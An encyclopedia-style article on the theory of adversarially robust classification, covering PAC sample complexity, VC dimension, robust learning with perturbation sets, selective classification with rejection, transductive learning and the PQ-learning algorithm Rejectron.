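# Adversarially robust learning with rejection and with access to the test set

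## The learning problem, the adversary, and the two extra powers of the learner

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of statistical learning theory that studies classifiers whose test inputs an adversary may alter or choose. Ordinary learning theory guarantees low error only when training and test data come from the same source. Spammers deliberately violate this condition when they redesign an image until it gets past a filter. Theorists have asked what guarantees are still possible in such cases, and how much they improve when the learner can use rejection, transduction, or both. Rejection allows the learner to decline to answer on some inputs. Transduction allows it to see all the test inputs, without their labels, before it labels any of them. Both ideas are decades older than the current interest in adversaries.

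### Learning without an adversary

In the basic problem, an unknown distribution D produces pairs (x, y) of an input x and a label y, which is 0 or 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical images, labeled 1 if they show a certain abnormality. The learner receives independent labeled examples from D and outputs a classifier h. The error of h is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from D. The learner competes with a class H of classifiers, such as all neural networks of a given architecture.

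A problem is realizable if some classifier in H makes no errors. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the learner only tries to come close to the best classifier in H. A problem can be agnostic because the labels are noisy, so that identical inputs carry different labels, or because the labels are noise-free but follow a rule outside H. For example, a detailed scan may determine whether the abnormality is there, but by a rule too complicated for the chosen class.

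The standard measure of how rich a class is, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is its VC dimension, d. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labeling of those points, it contains a classifier that produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, intervals on the line form a class in which each classifier outputs 1 inside its interval and 0 outside. This class can label two points in all four ways but cannot shatter three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so d = 2. For linear classifiers in the plane, d = 3. The dual VC dimension, d*, swaps the roles of classifiers and points. It is the largest number of classifiers whose outputs form every possible pattern as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10, though *Theoretical Foundations of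 Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) notes that the two dimensions are equal or at least polynomially related for linear classifiers and some neural networks.

The sample complexity of a class is the number of examples that a learner needs in order to come within ε of its target error with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever D may be. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, states the two classical answers side by side. Up to constant factors they are

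(d + log(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable case, and (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic case.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", with δ for the "probably" and ε for the "approximately". The 1/ε rate has a short derivation for a finite class of K classifiers. A classifier with error above ε labels n independent examples all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that any such classifier makes no mistakes is therefore at most K·e^(−εn), which falls to δ once n reaches (ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε. For infinite classes, the VC dimension plays the role of ln K. In the agnostic case even the best classifier makes mistakes, so a single mistake does not rule a classifier out. The learner has to compare error rates that differ by ε, which is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one, and that takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. Ben-David and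 Urner showed in 2014 that deterministic labels alone do not restore the 1/ε rate, because for every d some class of VC dimension d still needs about d/ε² examples when a fixed rule outside the class sets the labels.

With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 1,300 examples in the realizable case and 130,000 in the agnostic case. Halving ε doubles the first number and quadruples the second. The formulas show only how the required number of examples grows, because they omit constants that are often enormous in the proofs.

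The obvious way to learn is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the classifier in H with the fewest errors on the training examples. ERM reaches the agnostic rate. In the realizable case, it picks any classifier that fits all the data, and some such choices add a logarithmic factor to the rate. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that the learner can avoid this factor by splitting the sample into three equal parts, fitting one classifier perfectly to each part, and taking a majority vote. The constant in their bound is ten million, so such bounds should not be taken as literal estimates of the error. Between the two cases, *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a learner whose rate moves from the realizable to the agnostic one as the error of the best classifier in H rises from zero.

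A learner is proper if it always outputs a member of H. The vote of three is improper, because a majority of three members of H need not belong to H. The difference matters a great deal against an adversary but hardly matters in ordinary learning, where a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM, a proper learner, can learn every such class.

### An adversary that alters the input

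Small stickers on a traffic sign can make a self-driving car's vision system misread it. Montasser describes such attacks with a perturbation set U(x), which contains every input the adversary may substitute for x at test time. For images, U(x) often contains all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than a fixed amount γ. The theory requires only that U(x) is never empty. In the basic model, the adversary does not alter the training examples.

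The robust risk of a classifier h is the probability that a random example has at least one allowed perturbation which h gets wrong:

R_U(h; D) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ].

If U(x) contains only x, the robust risk is the ordinary error. The correct answer for z is the label y of the original input, which is reasonable if perturbing an input doesn't change what it is, as a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The robust form of ERM, RERM, picks the classifier in H with the lowest robust risk on the training examples. Adversarial training, the usual defence for neural networks, is a practical attempt to do this.

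A problem can be realizable under the ordinary loss but agnostic under the robust one. For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the label be 1 from 0.5 upwards, and let the adversary move x by up to 0.1 in either direction. The classifier with its threshold at 0.5 has ordinary error zero, but its robust risk is 0.2 because the adversary can push every input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the threshold. No other threshold does better. In robust learning theory, a problem is realizable when some classifier in H has robust risk zero, which requires inputs with different labels to be far enough apart that the adversary cannot move them to the same point.

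The first general result, from 2019, showed that finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, but not always with a proper learner. The number of examples in that result could be exponential in d, and it did not come down to the ordinary rate until work such as *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026).

### An adversary that submits anything

Some attackers make large changes to an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of people who post explicit images and evade the filter by laying a large colored rectangle over the picture. Anyone can see the change, and the altered image lies outside any small ball around the original. Unfamiliar inputs can also occur without an attacker. A system trained on lung scans taken before 2019 had no examples of COVID-19 to learn from, and may miss the abnormalities that the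 disease causes.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the test inputs be arbitrary. They allow a white-box adversary, who knows the training data, the distribution and the learning algorithm. The adversary cannot change the correct labeling rule f, which must be the same in training and at test time. They consider this assumption reasonable for explicit images, since US law defines an illegal image by the image itself. But if the law changes, f changes too, and their guarantees no longer hold.

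A learner with no extra powers cannot succeed, for two reasons. Some test inputs lie so far from all the training data that the data don't determine their labels. Also, almost any classifier that must label every input gets some wrong, and the adversary can fill the test set with copies of one such input. An error rate of one in a million on ordinary data then becomes 100% on the test set. The learner fails even in the realizable case and for a class as simple as intervals on the line.

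### The power to decline

Chow introduced the reject option in 1957, in work on character recognition. Chow's 1970 rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller loss c to declining to answer. The classifier should then decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the classifier outputs 1 if the probability of that label is above 0.8, outputs 0 if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. At a probability of 0.7, answering would give an average loss of 0.3, while declining would give a loss of 0.2. The rule is optimal, but it requires knowing these probabilities, which a learner with a finite sample does not know.

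Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, set a much stricter requirement for a learner that has only examples. They call a learner reliable if the program it outputs is never wrong. Such a program answers "yes" only on positive inputs, "no" only on negative inputs, and "I don't know" otherwise. A learner can trivially achieve this without looking at any data, by outputting a program that always answers "I don't know". They therefore also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

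Their method keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples so far and answers only when all the candidates agree. In the realizable case the true rule is among the candidates, so a unanimous answer must be correct. They illustrate this with the tax definition of a dependent. The training examples may not include an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, and it is better for the program to abstain than to misclassify her.

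A reliable learner is safe even from an adversary that can submit anything, because its guarantee covers every input, not just typical ones. But it often has to decline. Kivinen (1990), in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions*, proved that even rectangles under the uniform distribution require an exponential number of examples. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite sample is enough for arbitrary distributions. To see why, suppose all the data lie on a line segment that falls from upper left to lower right, and every training example has the label 0. For any point on the segment, there is a rectangle with its upper right corner at that point that touches the segment nowhere else. However many zeros the learner has seen, the next point could be the only positive, so the learner has to decline.

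Zero-error learning is not much easier for linear classifiers. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019) shows that for data uniform on a ball in k dimensions, the number of examples needed grows like (1/ε)^((k+1)/2), where ε is the rejection rate. In nine dimensions, halving the rejection rate takes about 32 times as many examples, whereas an ordinary learner needs about twice as many to halve its error. According to the paper, researchers had mostly dropped the zero-error model by the early 1990s.

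El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied it again as one end of a trade-off between errors and rejections. They proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors answers more inputs than the unanimity rule. For a finite class of K classifiers and m examples, the rule declines on at most a fraction (K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m of the inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The ordinary error bound derived earlier has ln K in place of K·ln 2. With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a learner that always answers has an error of at most 0.8%, while a learner that never errs may have to decline on up to 7.2% of inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also construct cases that match the rejection bound up to a constant, so its dependence on K cannot be avoided in general.

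For infinite classes, they found that the guarantee can vanish. In their example, the data lie on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, and a straight line passes between them. On each side, the region where all the consistent lines agree is a polygon with its corners at training points, and the arc meets that polygon only at the corners. Every new point therefore falls outside, and the learner rejects everything, however large the sample. When the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussians, however, the same rule does achieve a guaranteed share of answers. With noisy labels, zero error is out of reach, so *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) instead aims to match the best classifier in H on the inputs that the learner accepts.

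A selective classifier consists of a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it answers. Its coverage is the probability that an input falls in S, and its rejection rate is one minus the coverage. Goldwasser and colleagues define the error as the probability that an input is in S and h gets it wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener divide that probability by the coverage. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025), which studies rejection in current vision and language models, does the same. If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 wrong, its error is 4% by the first definition and 5% by the second. "Error" below refers to the first definition.

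Under that definition a classifier that rejects everything has error zero, which is the useless learner of 1988 again. Something has to rule it out, but a cap on rejections in the test set would be the wrong tool. If an adversary fills the test set with rubbish, the right response may be to reject nearly all of it. Goldwasser and colleagues count false rejections instead: cases where the learner abstains on an input that came from the clean distribution and that nobody altered. A learner that rejects everything fails this test completely, and one that rejects only the rubbish passes. (Heng and Soh use the same term for declining an input that the classifier would have labeled correctly, which is a different quantity.)

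### The power to see the test set first

An inductive learner fixes its classifier before it sees any test input. In transductive learning, which Vapnik set out in a 1998 book, the learner receives the labeled training examples and the whole test set without labels, and has to label only the test inputs. Semi-supervised learning also uses unlabeled data, but success is measured on future inputs from the same distribution.

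An attack by repetition shows most clearly how access to the test set helps against an adversary. Suppose a selective classifier fixes its predictor h and its acceptance set S in advance, and S contains one input that h gets wrong. If the adversary submits a thousand copies of that input, the classifier accepts them all because it judges each input separately. A learner that sees the whole test set can detect a thousand near-identical inputs in a region where the training data has almost none, and reject them all.

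Whether a learner can see the test set depends on the application. Some systems already classify in batches. Others must answer at once but can revisit their answers later. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could rerun its detector for offensive images each day, send the rejected ones to human inspectors and block them later. A hospital can still learn about a new disease if it notices an odd group of lung scans some weeks late. But a car approaching a traffic sign must act before a later correction could help. In some settings, the only test data available is unlabeled, as when a messaging service trains on public messages and privacy rules forbid anyone to label the private ones.

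The two adversaries and the two powers combine as follows. All entries assume that some classifier in H is perfect under the relevant loss.

| Powers of the learner | Adversary alters x within U(x) | Adversary submits any input |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Finite VC dimension suffices, but not always with a classifier from H (2019) | No guarantee: the adversary repeats one mistake |
| Rejection only | The learner may reject altered inputs but must answer clean ones (from 2021) | Zero errors are possible, but coverage can fall to zero |
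| Test set only | The learner labels a perturbed test set all at once (2021) | No guarantee: nothing settles the labels of far-off inputs |
| Both | The guarantee for arbitrary inputs applies, if alterations leave the correct label unchanged | Few errors and few false rejections whenever the VC dimension is finite (2020) |

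## 2019: finite VC dimension suffices for robust learning, but not with a classifier from the class

Before 2019, theorists expected robust learning to work much as ordinary learning does. The learner would run RERM on the training data and rely on uniform convergence, which means that, with enough examples, the training risk of every classifier in H is close to its true risk. If this holds for the robust risk, the classifier that does best on the training data cannot do much worse on new data. The same argument was the theoretical justification for adversarial training, which fits a network to the training examples and the worst perturbations that an attack algorithm can find.

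Schmidt and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that the gap between training and test performance can be far larger with an attack than without one. They also studied a mixture of two Gaussians in p dimensions, where ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples but robust learning needs at least on the order of √p/log p. It was unclear whether some learnable classes could not be learned robustly at all or RERM was the wrong method. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation sets, but that for some of these classes RERM and every other proper learner fail.

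### When robust fitting is enough

Uniform convergence of the robust risk depends on the VC dimension of a second class, the robust loss class. For each classifier h in H, this class contains a function that maps a labeled example (x, y) to 1 if h misclassifies any perturbation in U(x), and to 0 otherwise. If the robust loss class has VC dimension v, then with about (v + log(1/δ))/ε² training examples, every classifier's robust risk on the training set is within ε of its true robust risk, and RERM succeeds.

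When no U(x) has more than k members, v is at most about d·log k. Montasser proves this by counting. Together, n labeled examples have at most nk perturbations. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label nk points in at most (e·nk/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. The labels of the perturbations determine which of the n examples a classifier gets robustly wrong, so the robust losses form at most that many patterns. Shattering the n examples requires 2^n patterns, which exceeds this limit once n is large enough. For d = 10 and k = 100, the limit rules out shattering more than 116 examples. Increasing k to 10,000 raises this number only to 189.

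In the realizable case, a single run of RERM therefore succeeds with about d·log k/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) proved the lemma in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*. They also treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the learner plays a mixture of classifiers. Their bound for the game is about k·d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which grows much faster with k.

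The logarithm of k can still be large. If the adversary may raise or lower each pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit by one grey level, or leave it unchanged, then k = 3^784 and log₂ k is about 1,240, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If the inputs are real numbers and U(x) is a ball, k is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal found in 2018 that v can be arbitrarily larger than d in that case. Montasser and colleagues independently found a different example of this and built their impossibility proof on it.

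### A class of VC dimension 1 that defeats every proper learner

A version with two points on a line shows the idea. Let x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, both labeled 1, and let the adversary move an input by up to 1 in either direction. The class has four classifiers, which output 1 everywhere except at a few isolated "holes", where they output 0.

| Classifier | Holes | Robustly correct on x₁ | Robustly correct on x₂ |
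|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | yes | yes |
| B | 0.2 | no | yes |
| C | 10.2 | yes | no |
| D | 0.4 and 10.4 | no | no |

The last two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. But the four classifiers cannot shatter any two points on the line. They all output 1 at any point that is not a hole, each gives the two holes of D the same label, and none outputs 0 at holes of two different classifiers. Their VC dimension is therefore 1.

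The same construction works for any number m of well-separated points. It uses one classifier for each of the 2^m subsets of the points, with a hole near every point in the subset, and no two classifiers share a hole. H still has VC dimension 1, but the robust loss class has VC dimension at least m.

This breaks uniform convergence. With m = 1,000 equally likely points, a learner with 100 training examples has seen at most 100 of the points. Some classifier in the class has holes near exactly the points missing from the sample. Its robust risk is zero on the training data and at least 0.9 on new data. It labels all 1,000 original points correctly, so its ordinary error is zero on both and can't be used to detect the failure.

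RERM could still succeed in this class by happening to choose the classifier that has no holes. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues keep only classifiers with a fixed number of holes. For example, the class could consist of the 15 classifiers that have holes near exactly two of six well-separated points. The examples come from only four of the six points, with equal probability, and all have the label 1. The problem is realizable, because one classifier has its holes near the two unused points. A proper learner that sees two examples must choose which two points will have holes near them. If its examples came from different points, four points remain, of which two are in use, and the data don't show which. On average, one of the two chosen points is in use, so the robust risk is 1/4. If both examples came from the same point, the average risk is 0.3. Averaged over all choices of the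 four points, the best possible proper learner has a robust risk of about 0.26, although the class contains a perfect classifier.

For a learner with n examples, the general construction has 3n points, of which 2n are in use. Each classifier has holes near n of the 3n points. The average robust risk is again at least 1/4, and since a risk cannot exceed 1, the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

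A learner with more than n examples could still succeed on this class, so the last step is to build a single class on which proper learners fail at every sample size. The construction uses an infinite sequence of blocks of points, one for each n. Every classifier belongs to one block and outputs 0 at the original points of all the other blocks, which makes it useless there. The combined class still has VC dimension 1. However many examples a proper learner uses, it fails on some distribution on the matching block.

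The result concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution at once, as PAC learning requires. For any one distribution in the construction, a long enough sample would contain every point in its support, and RERM would then find the right classifier. The result also assumes an inductive learner. A 2021 result showed that a learner that sees the perturbed test set can label it with a member of H.

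With m points, the construction needs 2^(m−1) separate holes in each perturbation set, so sets with k members allow only about log₂ k points. Proper learners therefore sometimes need a number of examples that grows at least as fast as log k, even when d = 1, and the log k factor in the d·log k bound for RERM cannot be removed. These classes are artificial, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural network architecture of practical interest has the same problem.

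An improper learner can succeed on the six-point class by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers in it. No two of them share a hole, so at least two of the three output 1 at every input, and the majority is correct on all perturbations of all six points. The vote always outputs 1, and the class doesn't contain this constant classifier.

### Learning by a vote

The general learner also outputs a majority vote. It must choose the voters so that the majority is right on every perturbation of every training example. Suppose first that the problem is realizable and the learner has n examples.

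The algorithm first runs RERM on small subsamples of s examples each, where s is a constant times d. This produces a finite pool of classifiers, at most one per subsample. Each classifier is robustly correct on its own s examples but may be wrong on perturbations of the others.

The learner then replaces each training example by all its perturbations, with the same label. There may be infinitely many of these, so it groups together the perturbations on which exactly the same members of the pool are right. One representative of each group is enough, because a vote among pool members that is right on the representative is right on the whole group. Montasser and colleagues show that there are at most (e²n/d)^(d·d*) groups by applying Sauer's lemma with the roles of points and classifiers swapped, so that d* takes the place of d.

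The learner now picks the voters by boosting, a standard way to combine many mediocre classifiers into an accurate one. Boosting works if, for every weighting of the representatives, some classifier in the pool has weighted error below 1/3. If s representatives are drawn at random according to the weights, then by ordinary learning theory there is a positive probability that every classifier in H that fits them has weighted error below 1/3. So at least one set of s representatives has this property. Each point in this set is a perturbation of some training example. RERM, run on those training examples, classifies all their perturbations correctly, including the s points, so its output is a classifier in the pool with weighted error below 1/3.

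The boosting algorithm starts with equal weights on the representatives. In each round it adds a classifier from the pool with weighted error below 1/3 to the vote, then shifts weight towards the representatives that classifier mislabels. The number of rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the number of groups, so it is about d·d*·log(n/d). At the end, for each representative, at least 5/9 of the classifiers in the vote label it correctly. The same therefore holds for every perturbation of every training example.

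The vote has too many voters for a good bound. With d = 10, d* = 2,047 and a million examples, the logarithm of the number of groups is about 277,000. If each voter depends on ten examples, the vote could depend on 2.8 million, more than the learner has. The learner therefore keeps only a random sample of the voters, using a technique that Moran and Yehudayoff introduced in 2016. As in an opinion poll, the sample gives nearly the same vote shares as the full set. Because the dual VC dimension is d*, a sample of about d* voters can change the shares by less than 1/18 at all inputs simultaneously. The correct label had at least 5/9 of the full vote, so it keeps more than 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2.

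### Where the product d·d* comes from

The proof must still show that a vote which is robustly correct on the training data is also robust on new data. Uniform convergence is not available, so the proof uses sample compression. The final classifier depends only on the q training examples in the subsamples that produced its voters. There are about d* voters and each depends on about d examples, so q is about d·d*.

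Fix which q examples these are. The other n − q then act as fresh test data, and the earlier argument for a finite class of K classifiers applies. In place of K stands n^q, the largest possible number of ways to choose the q examples in order. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is therefore at most

(q·ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − q).

The argument needs only that each example is either robustly right or robustly wrong, and the VC dimension of the robust loss class never comes in. Solving for n gives a sample complexity of

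(d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε,

up to a constant factor. Since d* can be exponential in d, so can the bound.

For d = 10, the product d·d* is 100 if d* is 10, and 20,470 if d* takes its maximum of 2,047. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and q = d·d*, the compression bound requires about 117,000 examples in the first case and 36 million in the second. The ordinary formula gave about 1,300 for the same d, ε and δ. These figures leave out the constants hidden in q, so their ratio is more informative than their size.

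For perturbation sets with at most k members, the same method gives a second bound. The learner does not need to group the perturbations, because there are at most nk of them. Boosting then takes about log(nk) rounds, and without thinning the vote depends on about d·log(nk) examples. The sample complexity is therefore about d·log k/ε up to logarithmic factors, with no d*. Thinning removes k from the bound but adds the factor d*. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues did not know whether a proper learner could also avoid a linear dependence on k. The counting lemma published by Attias and colleagues shows that RERM can.

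Computation limits this learner far more than data does. The learner calls RERM on the order of n^d times, and boosting needs time and memory of order n^(d·d*). With 1,000 examples, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsamples of size ten. Montasser and colleagues accepted that the method might not be practical and suggested studying simpler ensembles. They also asked whether a linear dependence on d was possible. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that it was, without using compression.

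### When no classifier in the class is perfect

The learner described so far requires some classifier in H to have robust risk zero. Montasser and colleagues remove this requirement with a reduction that turns any learner for the realizable case into an agnostic learner. David, Moran and Yehudayoff devised the reduction in 2016 for ordinary learning.

The agnostic learner first uses RERM to find the largest part of the training data that some classifier in H fits robustly. Suppose that it has 1,000 examples and the best classifier is robustly correct on 930. The problem is realizable on those 930, so the reduction applies the realizable learner to them. The realizable learner only has to achieve a robust risk of at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. Let M be the number of examples it needs for this. For any weighting of the 930 examples, some sequence of M of them leads the realizable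 learner to a classifier with weighted robust risk at most 1/3, which is enough for boosting.

This time boosting works on the robust loss directly, so a voter counts as right on an example only if it is right on all of the example's perturbations. After 1 + 48·ln 930 rounds, or about 330, more than half of the voters are right in this sense on each of the 930 examples, so their majority vote is robustly correct on all 930. The vote can fail only on the other 70, so its robust risk on the training data is no higher than that of the best classifier in H.

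The vote depends on about M·log n examples, and a version of the compression bound for classifiers that make some training errors shows that it performs similarly on new data. The number of examples needed is

(M/ε²)·log²(M/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε²,

again up to a constant. For the 2019 learner, M is about d·d* up to a logarithmic factor. The reduction treats the realizable learner as a black box, so any later reduction in M lowers the agnostic bound too. Montasser uses it in this way in 2026.

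### Finite VC dimension is not necessary

Ordinary learning is impossible when the VC dimension d is infinite, but robust learning can still be possible, because a stronger adversary sometimes makes it easier. For example, let H contain every classifier on an infinite set of inputs, so that d is infinite, and let the adversary replace any input with any other. Every non-constant classifier then has robust risk 1. In the realizable case, one of the two constant classifiers must therefore be right, and a single example shows which.

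A natural replacement for d is the largest number of perturbation sets that H can label in every combination, with each set entirely 0 or entirely 1. A learner needs at least that many examples, up to a constant, but Montasser and colleagues show that this number can be zero for a class that nobody can learn robustly. Their example uses infinitely many pairs of balls, where the two balls of each pair touch at a single point. Every classifier in the class outputs 1 on the left ball and 0 on the right ball, except at the touching point, where the class allows every combination of labels across pairs. No ball can be entirely 0 under one classifier and entirely 1 under another, so the number is zero. If the data contain one center from each pair, either the left one with label 1 or the right one with label 0, the learner must give the touching point the label of whichever center is in use. It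 can't work out which center that is for unseen pairs from the pairs in its sample.

They therefore proposed the robust shattering dimension, which counts conflicts of this kind and is never larger than d. Each conflict is a point that the adversary can reach from two different originals. For every choice of one original per point, H must contain a classifier that robustly gives the chosen originals their required labels. If the dimension is r, every learner needs at least on the order of r/ε examples in the realizable case and r/ε² in the agnostic case. They could not determine whether a finite r is also enough for learning.

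## 2020: guarantees against arbitrary test inputs through rejection and test-set access

The 2019 learner is robust only to the perturbations in U(x), and it must be given U in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues removed these restrictions in 2020 by letting the learner reject test inputs and giving it access to the test set. They call this combination redaction, after blacking out passages in a document before its release. Training inputs come from a distribution P, test inputs can be anything, and the correct labeling rule f belongs to H.

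Under covariate shift, test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs but follow the same labeling rule. Earlier guarantees often assumed that test inputs occur only where training inputs can occur, which excludes new kinds of input. Without such an assumption, there was no guarantee even for learning intervals on the real line.

### Intervals on the line

Intervals show why the learner needs both rejection and access to the test set. It needs rejection because the training data may cover little of the line. If P puts all its probability on a single point, the learner sees only copies of that point in training and, without rejection, would have to guess everywhere else.

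Now suppose that P is spread continuously along the line and the learner has 10,000 training examples. If some of them are labeled 1, the true interval contains everything between the outermost 1s and ends before the nearest 0 on each side. Only the two gaps between a 1 and the neighboring 0 are in doubt. A learner that rejects every point in these gaps makes no errors on any test set, even without seeing the test set first. The gaps together contain about 4/10,000 of P on average, so false rejections are rare.

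The harder case is a training set with only 0s, as when a hospital wants to detect an abnormality that appears in none of its old scans. The true interval may then lie in any of the 10,001 gaps between or beyond the training points. A learner without access to the test set cannot safely answer in any gap, because if it answers 0 throughout one, the true interval may lie there and the adversary can take every test input from that interval. The learner would therefore have to reject every input that falls in a gap, which includes practically every clean input.

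A learner that sees 10,000 test inputs can count how many fall into each gap, reject every gap that contains more than k of them, and answer 0 elsewhere. Since the true interval lies within a single gap, the learner makes at most k errors, which is 1% of the test set when k = 100. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs, so the learner rejects at most 99 of the 10,001 gaps. Even if an adversary that knows P fills the 99 gaps where P has the most probability, those gaps contain only about 5.5% of P.

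A larger k allows more errors but reduces false rejections. The error rate is at most k/n. The learner rejects fewer than n/k gaps, and a typical gap contains about 1/n of P, so the false rejection rate is roughly 1/k. When k is √n, both rates are about 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor for the widest gaps. The general bound for classes of VC dimension d has the same form, √(d/n).

### PQ learning

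Goldwasser and colleagues state their guarantee in two settings. In the first, the test inputs are independent draws from a distribution Q, which can be completely different from P. The learner receives n labeled examples from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q, and outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it answers. Two quantities measure its performance:

rej_P = Pr over x from P [ x is not in S ]

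err_Q = Pr over x from Q [ x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x) ].

A learner PQ-learns H if, for every P, every Q and every f in H, it achieves

rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the running time must be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The learner can estimate its rejection rate on either distribution from held-out inputs, because this doesn't require labels. It gets no labels from Q, so it can't estimate err_Q this way and must rely on the theorem.

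The definition does not limit errors on P, but the learner can limit them by mixing fresh unlabeled inputs from P and Q in equal parts and treating the mixture as the test distribution. The error rate on the mixture is the average of the error rates on P and Q, so if the rejection rate on P plus the error on the mixture is at most 0.5%, then rej_P, err_P and err_Q add up to at most 1%. The same method covers several test distributions at once, but it requires a stricter target for the mixture.

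### Why the limit on rejections applies to P

The definition sets no fixed limit on rejections on Q because, as with a test set full of rubbish, the right response may be to reject nearly everything. A limit on rej_Q has to depend on how far apart P and Q are. One such limit is

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they do not overlap. The bound holds because one can draw an input from Q by drawing it from P and then changing it with probability TV(P, Q). The classifier rejects the result only if it rejects the original input or the input has changed.

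A second bound covers the inputs that are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P:

Pr over x from Q [ x is not in S and Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x) ] ≤ Λ·rej_P.

The proof adds up Q(x) over the rejected inputs of this kind. Each term is at most Λ·P(x), and the P(x) add up to at most rej_P, so the total is at most Λ·rej_P.

Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the second bound is much tighter. A classifier is trained on images of 100 equally common mushroom species to recognize which are edible. The test images show only ten equally common species, nine of them familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, since 91 of the training species are absent and the other nine are ten times as common as before. If the classifier rejects one of the 100 training species, so that rej_P is 1%, the first bound limits rejections to 92% of the test images. The second bound, with Λ = 10,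 limits them to 20% of the test images, with at most 10% from familiar species and 10% from the new one.

If the learner knew P and Q exactly, it could reject every input that is more than 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P. It would then reject less than a fraction ε of inputs from P, and the error of h on Q would be at most 1/ε times its error on P. With ε = 1%, a classifier with an error of 0.01% on P would have an error of at most 1% on Q.

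In general, however, the learner cannot estimate P and Q well enough to do this. If there are N possible inputs, it may need on the order of √N samples just to tell whether P and Q are identical or do not overlap at all, because a smaller set of samples is unlikely to contain any input twice. For images of 784 black or white pixels, √N is 2^392. The learner in the 2020 paper avoids this problem by looking only for disagreements between classifiers in H, which doesn't require estimating either distribution.

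### The game against a white-box adversary

In the second setting there is no Q, and an adversary composes the test set directly. The order of moves is as follows.

1. The learner receives n training inputs from P with their correct labels, and fixes a classifier h.
2. A clean test set z is formed from n further independent draws from P.
3. The adversary replaces as many inputs in z as it likes with inputs of its choice. It knows P, f, h, the training data, z and the learner's code.
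4. The learner receives the resulting test set without labels, and chooses the set S of inputs that it answers.

The adversary knows h but must commit to the test set before the learner chooses S. Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary can still work out in advance which S any test set would lead to. The adversary in PQ learning is weaker because it may know P, f and the algorithm when it chooses Q, but not the training sample or h.

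The error is the share of submitted test inputs that the learner answers wrongly. The other measure, rej_z, is the share of the clean set z that lies outside S, including inputs that the adversary replaced. The share of false rejections is therefore at most rej_z, and the total rejection rate on the submitted test set is at most rej_z plus the share of inputs that the adversary altered.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this setting is mainly of interest in the realizable case, because learning requires some relationship between training and test labels, and there is no test distribution here to provide one.

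### Rejectron

The learner does not know where h is wrong, but it knows that f is in H and agrees with h on all the training data. So if h is wrong on many test inputs, H contains a classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. The algorithm, Rejectron, searches for such classifiers and rejects the inputs on which they disagree with h.

Rejectron first runs ERM on the training data to obtain h, and starts with S as the set of all inputs. In each round t it gives every classifier c in H the score

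s_t(c) = (share of test inputs in S on which c and h disagree) − Λ·(share of training inputs on which c and h disagree),

where Λ = n + 1. Let c_t be the classifier with the highest score. If its score is at most ε, the algorithm stops and returns h and S. Otherwise it removes from S every input on which c_t and h disagree, and begins the next round.

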